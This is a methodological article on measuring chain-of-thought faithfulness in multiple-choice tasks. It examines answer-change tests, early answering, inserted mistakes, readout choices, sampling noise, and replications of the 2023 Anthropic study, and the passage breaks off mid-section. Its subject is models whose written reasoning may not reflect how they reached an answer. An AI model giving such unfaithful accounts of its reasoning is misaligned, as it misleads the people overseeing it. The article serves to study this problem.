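# How answer extraction and scoring change measured chain-of-thought faithfulness on multiple-choice tasks

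## What answer-change tests measure and the ways to read an answer

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a text. It produces a reply by repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text. Many models write out reasoning before answering, either because they are prompted to or because their training rewarded it. This reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), tends to raise accuracy on problems with several steps, and it reads like an account of how the model got to its answer. Researchers who study chain-of-thought faithfulness investigate whether that account is true.

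Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, defined a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition later work mostly repeats. They distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A fluent chain of thought is nearly always plausible, so finding it sensible is very little evidence that it is faithful.

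A model's prediction comes from billions of arithmetic operations, and nobody can yet extract the process behind it and compare it with the written chain of thought. Researchers instead remove or damage the chain of thought, ask the model the same question again, and check whether the answer changes. The idea is older than chain of thought. Jacovi and Goldberg describe "erasure" tests, in which the experimenter deletes the input words that an explanation marks as important and expects the decision to change.

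*FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the logic of answer-change tests. Given a question q, the model produces a chain C and then an answer a. The experimenter replaces C with an altered chain C′ and collects a second answer a′. If a′ differs from a, the altered material mattered. If a′ = a, it probably did not, and the model may have written the chain without using it to reach its answer. The experimenter can insert a mistake into one sentence, delete a step, paraphrase the text, or cut everything after a certain point. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced early answering, which cuts the chain at successive points and demands an answer each time. Removing the whole chain allows a comparison between answers given with full reasoning and with none.

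Over n questions the result is a single number:

answer-change rate = (number of questions with a′ ≠ a) / n

The same-answer rate is one minus this. Some papers print the same-answer rate under the name "unfaithfulness", which puts an interpretation into the label.

The answer-change rate is usually larger than the change in accuracy. A change in accuracy is a net effect, so a question that goes from right to wrong cancels one that goes from wrong to right. The answer-change rate counts both, along with moves from one wrong option to another. An example from outside the faithfulness literature is *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026), which compared small models before and after compressing their weights from 16 bits to 4. On HaluEval, where the model has to pick a correct answer over a fabricated one, the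 accuracy of Gemma-3-1B moved by 0.6 points while 7.8% of the items switched between right and wrong. Errors in reading answers that affect different questions in the two conditions tend to cancel out in an accuracy difference, but they add extra changes to the answer-change rate.

Most of these tests use multiple-choice questions, because a fixed list of options makes "the same answer" easy to define. Five sets recur:

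- ARC consists of grade-school science questions, in an Easy part and a Challenge part whose questions resist simple word matching.
- OpenBookQA asks elementary-school science questions.
- LogiQA takes logical-reasoning problems from China's civil service examination, in English translation.
- AQuA is a collection of algebra word problems.
- MMLU draws mainly on examination questions and covers 57 subjects, from the sciences to the humanities.

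### Why the result is only a proxy

A model may give the same answer without its chain even when the chain was honest. For example, it may already know that metal conducts heat better than wood, reason honestly to that conclusion, and still give the same answer once the chain is removed. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that the test with inserted mistakes assumes the model needs the chain to answer correctly. When it doesn't, the test cannot distinguish reliance on the chain from reliance on the question. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, makes this objection a condition for interpreting the test. Let acc be accuracy with the chain and acc₀ accuracy from the question alone. If acc − acc₀ is no bigger than some small threshold, the model could have answered from the question, so answers that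 survive damage to the chain are not evidence about the chain's role. Garcia recommends measuring this gap before damaging the chain. This fits an observation that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites from earlier work, that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Low answer-change rates on easy questions are therefore weak evidence about faithfulness.

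A changed answer is also ambiguous. Many chains end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and a model that reads a damaged chain may copy the number in that line. Garcia tested this with a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, on 300 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems without answer options. Corrupting the last third of the chain cut accuracy by 76 points when the chain ended in an explicit answer line. When Garcia removed only that line, the same corruption cut accuracy by 4 points, so most of the apparent dependence on late reasoning was dependence on the answer line.

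Garcia's paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and the effect is weaker in larger models. When Garcia gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final line, models of 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63 to 100% of cases, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in about 1%. The warning applies most strongly to small open models, which academic groups can most easily afford to test.

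Tests that remove or damage the chain cannot detect some kinds of unfaithfulness. A chain can be necessary for the answer and still leave out the hint in the prompt that influenced that answer. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, distinguish tests of whether the answer depends on the chain from tests of whether the chain discloses what influenced the answer, and both from tests of individual steps. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also distinguishes sufficiency, where the chain determines the answer, from necessity, where disturbing the chain changes the answer. Answer-change tests provide evidence about necessity. Lanham and colleagues noted that showing the reasoning was not composed after the conclusion rules out only some kinds of unfaithfulness.

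Parcalabescu and Frank would drop the word "faithfulness" altogether. They argue that all answer-change tests compare outputs with outputs and so measure self-consistency, which a faithful model must have but an unfaithful one may have too. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) defends the term on the grounds that if an intervention on the input shifts the model's output distribution, the model's reasoning depends on that input in that context. The two sides agree on what the experiment establishes but disagree about how much of "faithfulness" it covers. The safe reading of a published rate is the narrower one, that it measures how much the answer depends on the text of the chain under one particular way of asking.

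Shen and colleagues checked the tests against expert judgement. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled over a thousand chains from four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) as faithful or unfaithful. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, agreement between early answering and these labels ran from −15 to 39 across the sixteen combinations of model and dataset, and was below chance in seven of them. However, the experts judged from the text, and Jacovi and Goldberg had argued that people cannot judge faithfulness this way and end up rating plausibility instead. The poor agreement shows that the two methods measure different things, but not which is closer to the truth.

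### Reading an answer off the model

Everything above assumes that a and a′ are known. But a language model outputs next-token probabilities or text, and a rule, called the readout, must convert these into A, B, C or D. Below, x is everything in the model's context when it answers (the question, any reasoning and any closing cue), and argmax_k means "the option k for which the quantity is largest".

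**Letter probability.** The prompt lists the options with their letters and ends in a cue such as "Answer:". The readout compares the probabilities of the letters L_k as the next token:

answer = argmax_k P(L_k | x)

Scoring only the option label takes one pass through the model and involves no sampling. Because the text of the options isn't scored, its length cannot bias the result. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a shared benchmark task on Arabic and Islamic culture, cites this as a reason for using the method.

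**Option text.** Here the letters play no part in the score. The readout takes the wording of option k, a string of tokens y_k1, y_k2 and so on, and adds up the log-probabilities of those tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

S_k = Σ_j log P(y_kj | x, y_k1 … y_k(j−1))

answer = argmax_k S_k

Each term is zero or negative, so every extra token can only lower the sum, and short options have a built-in advantage. The usual remedy divides by length:

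answer = argmax_k S_k / ℓ_k

where ℓ_k is the number of tokens in the option. Practice varies even here. *Models Know Models Best* (2026), a comparison of formats across 22 models, divides by tokens, while *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than a hundred languages, divides by bytes. In its classic "cloze" form the prompt shows the question alone, and the model never sees the competing options. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, also describe a hybrid, with the lettered options on display and the wording scored.

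**Generated answer.** The model writes a reply g, and a parser, which may be a search pattern (a "regex") or a second model, looks for the option in it:

answer = parse(g)

Parsing the answer from generated text is closest to how people use the systems, and it is the only method available for many commercial models, because their providers do not release token probabilities. Its weakness is the parser, since models phrase their answers differently and a pattern that suits one may miss another. As Biderman and colleagues point out, the resulting score then reflects both how well the model answers and how well it follows a format. If the parser finds no valid option (a parse failure), the experimenter has to decide whether to drop the question, count it as a change or ask again.

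*Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (2024) compares free generation, string scoring and label scoring with two other rules, one that aggregates ratings and one that measures the similarity of embeddings (numerical representations of text). The faithfulness studies that follow rely almost entirely on letters, option wording and parsed text.

Whether a test scores the wording or the letter of each option can have a large effect on accuracy. Biderman and colleagues ran several models from 2022 and 2023 on ARC Challenge twice, first scoring the wording of each option without listing the options in the prompt, then listing them and scoring their letters. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 50.1% with wording to 72.4% with letters, while Falcon-7B's fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give on four options. Falcon-7B could clearly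 identify some correct answers by their wording that it could not identify by letter. An answer-change rate computed from its letters would have measured shifts in near-random guesses.

Researchers can't always choose freely how to read a model's answer. *Global PIQA* scores option wording for models without instruction tuning (training to follow requests) and reads generated text for the rest. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of university-level mathematics, ranks options by probability for open models but reads generated text for closed ones, because their probabilities aren't available. A faithfulness study that covers both open and closed models faces the same problem. If it reads answers differently for different models, part of any difference it finds between them may come from the reading method.

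Forcing an answer controls when the model has to answer, so it is separate from the choice of readout, although it is sometimes listed as one. The experimenter stops the reasoning at a chosen point and appends a cue, such as "So the most likely option is". They can then compare the probabilities of the option letters, score each option's text as the continuation, or let the model keep writing and parse its output. Lanham and colleagues combined a forced answer with letter probabilities, but early answering does not require that pairing, so two papers can both report "early answering" and have measured the answer in incompatible ways. The no-reasoning condition is also a forced answer, with the cut at the beginning. Letter and option-text readouts need a fixed position for taking probabilities, so experimenters normally add a cue even after a complete chain, whereas a generated answer can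 also appear without a cue at the end of the model's reasoning.

### An invented question, read five ways

The question, model and numbers in this example are invented. The question is "Which of these would dry a wet shirt soonest?" and the options are (A) sunlight, (B) a warm wind on a dry day, (C) cool shade, and (D) morning fog. Suppose option A is one token long and option B is seven.

With no reasoning, the letter probabilities after the cue are 0.45 for A, 0.40 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.05 for D. After a full chain of thought about evaporation and moving air, they are 0.20 for A, 0.75 for B, 0.03 for C and 0.02 for D.

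When the options are scored by their wording, the summed log-probability of "sunlight" is −2.1 without reasoning and −1.9 with it. Reasoning raises the sum for "a warm wind on a dry day" from −10.5 to −4.9, or from −1.5 to −0.7 per token. Options C and D score far lower throughout.

When the model writes freely without reasoning, it replies "A warm wind would dry it soonest, so (B)". With reasoning, its reply ends with "The answer is (B)". The reply without reasoning gives B even though A was the most likely letter at the cue, because the letter a model ranks highest at a fixed position may not be the one it goes on to write. Two parsers read these replies. One looks for a letter in brackets. The other is less careful and takes the first capital A, B, C or D that stands alone, so it mistakes the article "A" in the no-reasoning reply for the answer.

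| Readout | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Answer changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable letter | A | B | yes |
| Option wording, summed | A | A | no |
| Option wording, per token | B | B | no |
| Generated text, letter in brackets | B | B | no |
| Generated text, first lone capital | A | B | yes |

Every row uses the same model and the same two conditions. With letter probabilities, the reasoning changes the answer, so a study would count the question as evidence that the chain matters. With the summed wording score, the answer stays the same. Both versions of the wording score show no change, but they pick different answers, so two scoring methods can have identical same-answer rates while disagreeing on every question. The sloppy parser gives the same result as the letter probabilities, but for a reason unrelated to the question about drying shirts.

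The chain had an effect even in the rows where the table has "no". In every one of them, it raised the log-probability of option B's wording by 5.6. The answer under the summed score stayed the same because "sunlight" is one short word, which gave it an initial lead too large for that increase to close.

The method used to read an answer can reverse the sign of a measured change, even with the model and the items held fixed. For SmolLM2-1.7B on 2,000 HaluEval items, Abbas and colleagues found that 4-bit compression raised accuracy by 9.8 points when they scored option wording per token, raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.8 points when they summed the token scores, and lowered it by 13.6 points when they scored letters. Averaging the letter score over both orders of the options still left a drop of 7.3 points. Across 64 such before-and-after comparisons, the changes measured with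 letters and with per-token wording correlated at 0.10, well below the limit of about 0.77 set by noise alone. These figures do not transfer to faithfulness tests on larger models, because the study compared numerical precisions rather than answers with and without reasoning, and every model had fewer than two billion parameters, a size at which several of them pick letters largely by position.

The general reason, which Abbas and colleagues also give, is that an error that is the same in both conditions can shrink a measured difference in accuracy, but only an error that differs between them can create or reverse one. Removing a chain of thought is a much bigger change than rounding some of the model's weights, so it would be surprising if every method of reading the answer worked equally well with and without it. A model that has just written three sentences of argument is likely to state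 a letter in a standard form, while the same model asked to answer without reasoning first may begin with an unrelated remark.

### The noise floor of sampling

A readout can also produce changes when nothing has changed at all. Suppose the model's probabilities over four letters are p = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and suppose the chain has no influence, so that the distribution is identical with and without it. If the experimenter takes the most probable letter, both conditions give the first option and the answer-change rate is 0%. If the experimenter instead draws a letter at random from p in each condition, the two draws match on option k with probability p_k × p_k. They differ with probability

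1 − Σ_k p_k² = 1 − (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.48

On a set of questions like this one, the test would show 48% of answers changing when the reasoning is removed, even if the model ignores its reasoning completely. This floor depends on how sure the model is. It is about 6% at p = (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and 75% for a model that guesses evenly among four options. Hard questions therefore show more spurious changes than easy ones. One would expect the real effect to be larger on hard questions too, since models rely on reasoning more for them.

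Sampling settings also change the floor. The sampler divides the log-probabilities by the temperature before converting them back to probabilities, so temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution. The 48% falls to 36% at a temperature of 0.8, and to 0% at temperature zero, where the sampler always picks the most likely token. A rate from sampled answers is hard to interpret unless the paper gives the temperature.

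If the answer distribution is p without reasoning and a different distribution q with it, letters sampled from the two disagree with probability 1 − Σ_k p_k q_k, which is 60.6% for the shirt question. But two draws without reasoning differ 62.5% of the time, so repeating that condition would show slightly more change than adding the reasoning, even though the reasoning moved option B from 0.40 to 0.75. Running each condition twice corrects for this by giving each condition's floor, the rate at which its own answers differ. The floor with full reasoning is 39.6%, so the two floors average 51.1%, and the disagreement between conditions exceeds that average by 9.5 points. This excess always equals half the sum of the squared differences between p and q, so it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

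Taking the most probable letter removes randomness only from the last step. The chain is usually sampled (Lanham and colleagues used temperature 0.8), so two chains for the same question can lead to different letters. Truncating a given chain avoids this randomness because the text before the cut stays fixed. Inserting a mistake and letting the model continue from there reintroduces it, because the continuation is a new sample.

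Even without sampling, a few answers can change between runs because computers process questions in batches, and tiny rounding differences depend on which questions share a batch. Abbas and colleagues scored 500 HaluEval items with six models in four batch arrangements. Rearranging the batches changed at most 0.6% of choices at 16-bit precision and between 0.8% and 6.4% with a common 8-bit compression scheme, while repeating an identical arrangement changed none. The 16-bit changes are negligible, but on a task where the chain of thought changes only one answer in twenty, the 8-bit changes can be as large as the effect being measured.

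## The 2023 Anthropic study and its final-answer prompt

The usual procedure for these tests comes from a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at Anthropic. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model that was first trained to predict text, then trained to be a helpful assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies people prefer. The model's scores are now out of date, but the procedure is still in use, and some ambiguity remains about how it determines the model's answer.

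The study used eight multiple-choice sets on which the researchers expected explicit reasoning to help: ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, OpenBookQA, LogiQA, AQuA, MMLU, HellaSwag, and TruthfulQA. HellaSwag involves choosing the right continuation of a short text, with examples that are trivial for people but hard for language models. TruthfulQA consists of factual questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions.

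### From a chain of thought to a letter

The model first sees a question with its lettered options and writes its reasoning after the words "Let's think step by step". The experimenters then add a user turn that asks "Given all of the above, what's the single, most likely answer?" and begin the assistant's reply with "The single, most likely answer is (". They record the probability the model gives each option's letter as the next token. The wording slightly modifies a prompt from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), in which participants answered MMLU questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant.

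The open bracket matters because almost any sensible continuation after it is a letter. After a bare "Answer:", a model might continue with a letter, the wording of an option, or "The", so the letters would share only part of the probability. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a companion study from Anthropic, used the same device with slightly different words, "The correct answer is choice (".

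For each question, Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 chains of thought at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95. They used a standard tool to split the chains into sentences. The chains averaged four sentences, and 89% had three to six. For early answering, they cut each chain after every sentence and asked for the answer as they did with the full chain, without letting the model write any more reasoning. At each cut, they measured the share of chains for which the answer matched the one given after the complete chain.

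The earliest cut leaves no reasoning at all. If the rest of the prompt stayed as described, the invitation to think step by step was followed directly by a request to answer "given all of the above". That sequence is odd, and its oddness may have caused some of the answer changes at this cut.

Lanham and colleagues do not say, in the main text or the appendices, how they turned the letter probabilities into an answer. They may have taken the most probable letter, sampled a letter from the probabilities, or calculated the chance that two sampled letters would match. Taking the most probable letter is the natural guess, since they prompted the model for the "most likely" answer and recorded probabilities. But they plot the "chance of giving the same answer", and in a general remark about chain of thought they describe the answer as "sampled" after the reasoning.

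### Area over the curve, task by task

Plotting agreement with the final answer against the share of the chain provided gives a curve that ends at 100%. The area over the curve (AOC) is the area between this curve and the 100% line, on a scale from 0 to 1. A high value means the model reached its final answer only after much of its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues calculated an AOC for each chain length and averaged them, weighted by the share of chains of each length.

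The experimenters also tested the effect of inserted mistakes. A second model, without the assistant training, rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error. The original model continued from there, and the experimenters asked for the answer as before. They judged at least 80% of the inserted mistakes plausible.

| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, inserted mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
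|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed fewer than 10% of answers on OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets, but more than 60% on AQuA. The model could mostly do the first three tasks without reasoning, so their low values are weak evidence about faithfulness.

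LogiQA has the second-highest AOC, yet reasoning raised its accuracy by only about one point. HellaSwag has a higher AOC than four of the tasks on which reasoning helped, although reasoning lowered its accuracy by 4.7 points. Lanham and colleagues concluded that a chain of thought may be faithful even when it does not improve performance. That conclusion is fair if the reasoning caused the answers to change, with gains and losses cancelling out.

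The AOC depends partly on how a letter is picked from the model's probabilities, and the paper does not state its rule. Suppose that on a typical LogiQA question the model gives one letter a probability of 0.85 and the other three 0.05 each, regardless of the reasoning. If the most probable letter is always picked, the answer never changes and the AOC is zero. If letters are drawn at random according to these probabilities, two draws differ 27% of the time, and a four-sentence chain gets an AOC of about 0.24, close to the published 0.26. I have no reason to think the LogiQA result is noise of this kind, but the paper does not give enough detail to rule it out.

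 On ARC Easy the question hardly arises, since an AOC of 0.02 leaves room for only two or three points of random disagreement.

On every task, the values in the inserted-mistakes column are higher than those in the early-answering column. Sampling may explain some of the difference, because the model writes a new continuation after each mistake. In a related test, Lanham and colleagues paraphrased the chain and plotted how often two independent chains agree by chance, but they give no such baseline for inserted mistakes.

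### One curve, two headline numbers

An invented example shows how the AOC relates to the answer-change rate. Take chains of four sentences, and suppose the answer matches the final one in 60% of cases with no reasoning, then in 70, 80, 90 and 100% after one, two, three and four sentences. Lanham and colleagues do not specify how they measured the area. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used a trapezoidal sum, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines, and the example assumes the same rule:

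area under the curve = ¼ × (60/2 + 70 + 80 + 90 + 100/2) = 80%

AOC = 1 − 0.80 = 0.20

Comparing only the two ends of the same curve gives an answer-change rate of 100 − 60 = 40%. One paper could therefore report 0.20 and another 40% from identical data. A reader who took both as "the share of answers that depend on the reasoning" would think the second paper's model was twice as faithful.

Doubling the AOC does not convert one number into the other, because the AOC also depends on when the answers settle:

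| Agreement after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 sentences | Answer-change rate with no reasoning | AOC |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 100, 100, 100, 100% | 40% | 0.05 |
| 60, 70, 80, 90, 100% | 40% | 0.20 |
| 60, 60, 60, 60, 100% | 40% | 0.35 |

The AOC also depends on how the area is calculated. The middle curve's AOC is 0.25 if each cut's value holds until the next cut, and 0.15 if each value applies back to the previous cut.

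The published numbers allow a rough estimate of when in the chain answers settled. If agreement with the final answer rises steadily along the chain, the trapezoid rule gives an AOC of half the answer-change rate. On OpenBookQA that rate was below 10%, so a steady rise would have given an AOC below 0.05. The published value is 0.07, which suggests that the few answers that changed tended to settle late. On AQuA, Lanham and colleagues note that agreement stayed low until the final two sentences.

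In the companion study, Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared ordinary chains of thought with reasoning that splits a question into subquestions, using the same base model as Claude 1.3. Their truncation score is an area, 10.8 for ordinary chains and 20.5 when the model answered each subquestion in a separate context. Their score for inserted mistakes is instead a plain answer-change rate, 9.6% and 33.6% for the same two methods. They rescaled the scores and averaged them with a measure of susceptibility to bias to get one faithfulness score. They pooled chains of all lengths and tasks, and two of their four tasks had only yes-or-no questions. Their 10.8 is therefore not a repeat measurement of any figure in the 2023 task table, as they warn in a footnote.

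Later papers have credited tests to Lanham and colleagues while changing the outcome measured. Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain with strings of dots to test whether extra tokens alone improve accuracy, and found no gain. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes its filler test to them, but replaces the chain with a single set of three dots and counts the chain as faithful if the prediction changes. *LIFT* (2025) credits them with a truncation measure, but defines it as the fall in the answer's log-probability, which can show an effect even when the answer does not change.

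### Model size, and a switch to written numbers

When comparing models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues saved computation by skipping the intermediate cuts and measuring only how often the answer changed between no reasoning and full reasoning. They justified this by noting that the rate is a good predictor of how tasks rank by AOC.

On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On six, it changed its answer most often of all the sizes tested, so the rate rose with size and then fell. "Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" attributes this pattern to the smallest models being unable to make use of reasoning and the largest often being able to answer without it. Models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from a chain of thought, which supports the first part of that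 explanation. These results are the source of the often repeated claim that larger models reason less faithfully, which a 2024 replication on open models later tested.

The letter readout could also explain the low rates of the smallest models. Some letter always has the highest probability, even when the model cannot tell which option is right. A small model that favours the first option regardless of the question will give the same answer in both conditions, so the test will count its reasoning as ignored. The study includes no check, such as reordering the options, that would distinguish this bias from a real failure to use the reasoning.

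The study then repeated the comparison on addition problems, controlling the difficulty by varying how many numbers the model had to add (2, 4, 8 or 16) and whether these had two digits or three. Instead of choosing from a list of options, the model had to write an integer between a pair of XML tags, which show a program where the answer begins and ends. The two smallest models, with 810 million and 1.6 billion parameters, did not reliably produce an integer in this format, so the addition results exclude them.

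As the exclusion shows, a written answer can visibly fail when a model can't do the task, whereas letter probabilities still give a valid letter that is counted as data. A same-answer rate also means something different in the two settings, because random guesses among a few letters often match, while guesses at a three-digit sum almost never do.

The same-answer rate still rose with model size on every addition task, and at a given size it was higher on easier problems. Because the models wrote these answers as integers, this pattern makes it less likely that the letter readout alone caused the fall in answer changes from 13 to 175 billion parameters. The addition results don't help with the smallest models, because the two that would matter most are missing from them.

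### When the chain already names the letter

Lanham and colleagues illustrate their prompt with a sample in which the model calculates that 7.2% of a fictional population own at least four televisions and ends with "The correct answer is choice (D)". The experimenters then ask for the most likely answer and start the model's reply for it, stopping at an open bracket, so the model only has to write D again.

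The study accounted for this in its paraphrasing test by rewording only the beginning of each chain and letting the model write the rest. A footnote explains that the model almost always states its final answer near the end, so it would trivially have given the same answer if the whole chain had been paraphrased.

Copying affects some of their tests more than others. In early answering, cutting the chain before its last sentence usually removes the stated answer, so the model usually cannot copy it at the earlier points on the curve. It can copy the answer from the complete chain. If agreement jumps when the last sentence is added, as in the bottom row of the example above, the model may have finished its calculation there, or it may have copied the letter stated in that sentence. Both are plausible for AQuA, where the answers settled in the last two sentences.

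In the inserted-mistake test, the model writes a new ending after the mistake and normally states an answer in it, which the final prompt then collects. The test therefore measures whether the mistake misled the rest of the reasoning. This is reasonable to measure, but it is different from whether the final answer depends on the chain.

The comparison between no reasoning and full reasoning measures two different things, although both conditions use the same readout. After a full chain, the most probable letter is usually the one the model has just written, so the readout in effect recovers a generated answer. With no reasoning, there is no earlier letter to copy, so the readout ranks the letters from the question alone. If the model's letter ranking and its written answers would have differed anyway, the test counts that difference as an effect of the reasoning.

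Researchers who want to control for stated answers must first find them, which is harder in multiple choice than in arithmetic. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) looks for the earliest point where a chain reveals the correct answer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the answer may appear as an option or a paraphrase, so the study uses a second language model as a judge instead of searching for a fixed string.

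### What happens without the answer line

Garcia tested the copying explanation directly, though on arithmetic. The chains came from the worked solutions in GSM8K, and the corruption swapped plus for minus, raised numbers by one and made similar substitutions. When applied to the last third of a chain, these rules also change a closing "The answer is 24" to "The answer is 25", which gives the model a wrong answer to copy. In this test, Qwen 2.5-3B lost 76 points of accuracy with the answer line and 4 without it, a ratio of about 19.

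The ratio is less exact than it looks. Garcia presents it as a matched comparison on 300 problems, but the detailed tables show that the larger drop, from 97% to 21%, was measured on a set of 100. The smaller drop has a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 7.2 points, so even if the larger drop is exact, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 11 to 95. The qualitative result still holds, since a drop of 7 points would be far smaller than one of 76.

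Removing the answer line also had side effects. Garcia replaced it with a placeholder sentence, and an early version that mentioned verifying the computation led Qwen 2.5-7B to put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. Even with a neutral placeholder, the model's accuracy on uncorrupted chains was only 27%, compared with 61% with the answer line. Among the 76 problems it solved in both formats, late corruption reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points with the line and 11 without it. This suggests the same conclusion, but the 76 problems are a selected group.

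Another experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The figures are the shares of correct answers:

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 100% | 100% |
| wrong | correct | 95% | 99% |
| correct | wrong | 40% | 35% |
| wrong | wrong | 2% | 5% |

When the answer line was correct, spoiling the reasoning hardly mattered. Garcia rightly takes this as evidence that the answer text dominates. But the lower two rows show that the reasoning still mattered when the line was wrong. Given correct reasoning, the smaller model still answered correctly 38% of the time and the larger one about 31%, so these models did not simply copy the last number they saw.

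The conflicting-answer tests extend the third row of that table, correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, to more models:

| Model | Correct, with a correct line | Correct, with a wrong line | Followed the wrong line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 100% | 93% | 6% |
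| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 96% | 94% | 1% |

The weakening with size is uneven. The three 14-billion-parameter models range from 6 to 48%, so size is only part of the explanation. The tests also differed in the number of problems and the strength of the wording. Sensitivity to late corruption declined more slowly with size. Qwen 2.5-14B still lost 17 points with the answer line present and 2 without it. Qwen 2.5-32B, given chains without the line, lost no more than 2 points wherever the chain was corrupted.

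The 100% rate for Qwen 2.5-7B depends on how Garcia extracted the answers. The model often wrote the planted number with a minus sign, −520 for 520. Counting only exact matches gives a 30% rate of following the wrong line, and ignoring the sign gives 100%. With a milder wording of the line, the rate was 59%. The model never gave the correct answer under either extraction rule, so Garcia relies on that finding more than on how often the model followed the wrong line.

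The position of the wrong answer also affected how often the model copied it. When Garcia moved it from the end of the chain to a header above the question, the 7-billion-parameter model followed it in 2% of cases instead of 59%. In the 2023 prompt, the stated letter comes at the end of the reasoning, just before the request for an answer, where copying was strongest. Lanham and colleagues had also suggested that models without assistant training might rely more heavily on their own text. Garcia's results are consistent with this, since the version of Qwen 2.5-7B without instruction tuning followed the wrong line 90% of the time.

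The model could still have used the reasoning while writing it. Garcia also stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after each step of its own chains on 200 problems and asked for the answer, which is early answering with a written reply. Accuracy was 1.5% with no steps, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after the complete chain. The model could not give most of the correct answers at the start, and much of the gain came before the end. Early answering can therefore detect dependence on reasoning in a model that would also copy a stated answer. Experimenters have since applied the same procedure to reasoning models, which write much longer chains.

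The evidence outside mathematics consists of 150 commonsense questions with short written answers, such as "grateful" or "the fire grows". Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong final line in 76% of cases and the 7B version in 66%. But simply deleting the final step cut the smaller model's accuracy from 82% to 35%, whereas on GSM8K the same model was right 96% of the time without the final step. The final step in the commonsense set therefore seems to have held information that the earlier steps lacked, perhaps just the expected wording, since the model had no options to choose from.

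Lettered options would supply that wording and also give the model a single character to copy. Garcia did not test lettered options but names ARC Challenge as a possible extension. Researchers could easily run the control on the 2023 protocol by deleting the sentence that names the letter from an otherwise complete chain, asking for the answer again, and counting how many answers change. Lanham and colleagues report no such run, so it is unknown how much of AQuA's 0.44 comes from the last sentence's reasoning and how much from its letter.

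## Same letter or same option in the 2024 replication

The 2023 study left open whether its smallest models ignored their reasoning or simply favoured one letter. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated its comparison between no reasoning and full reasoning on open models, and varied the order of the options to find out. They could not get Anthropic's models in a range of sizes, so they used three public families:

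- Llama 2 is a family of chat models from Meta, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.
- FLAN-T5 runs from 77 million to 11.3 billion parameters, and Bentham and colleagues grouped it with the related 20-billion-parameter FLAN-UL2. Its developers trained it to follow instructions but not on human preferences.
- Pythia DPO is a set of small research models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on Anthropic's data about which replies people prefer.

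Bentham and colleagues kept the eight tasks and the sampling settings. They prompted for the final answer with "So the right answer is (" and restricted the choice to the tokens for the option letters. All of these models are far weaker than current ones, so the rates are only of historical interest, but the scoring problem the study exposed can affect any study that identifies answers by letter.

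### Why a restricted readout always finds an answer

Suppose that, after the open bracket, a model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.004, 0.002, 0.002 and 0.001, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The restricted readout considers only the four letters and returns A, so any lean towards one letter looks like a stable answer.

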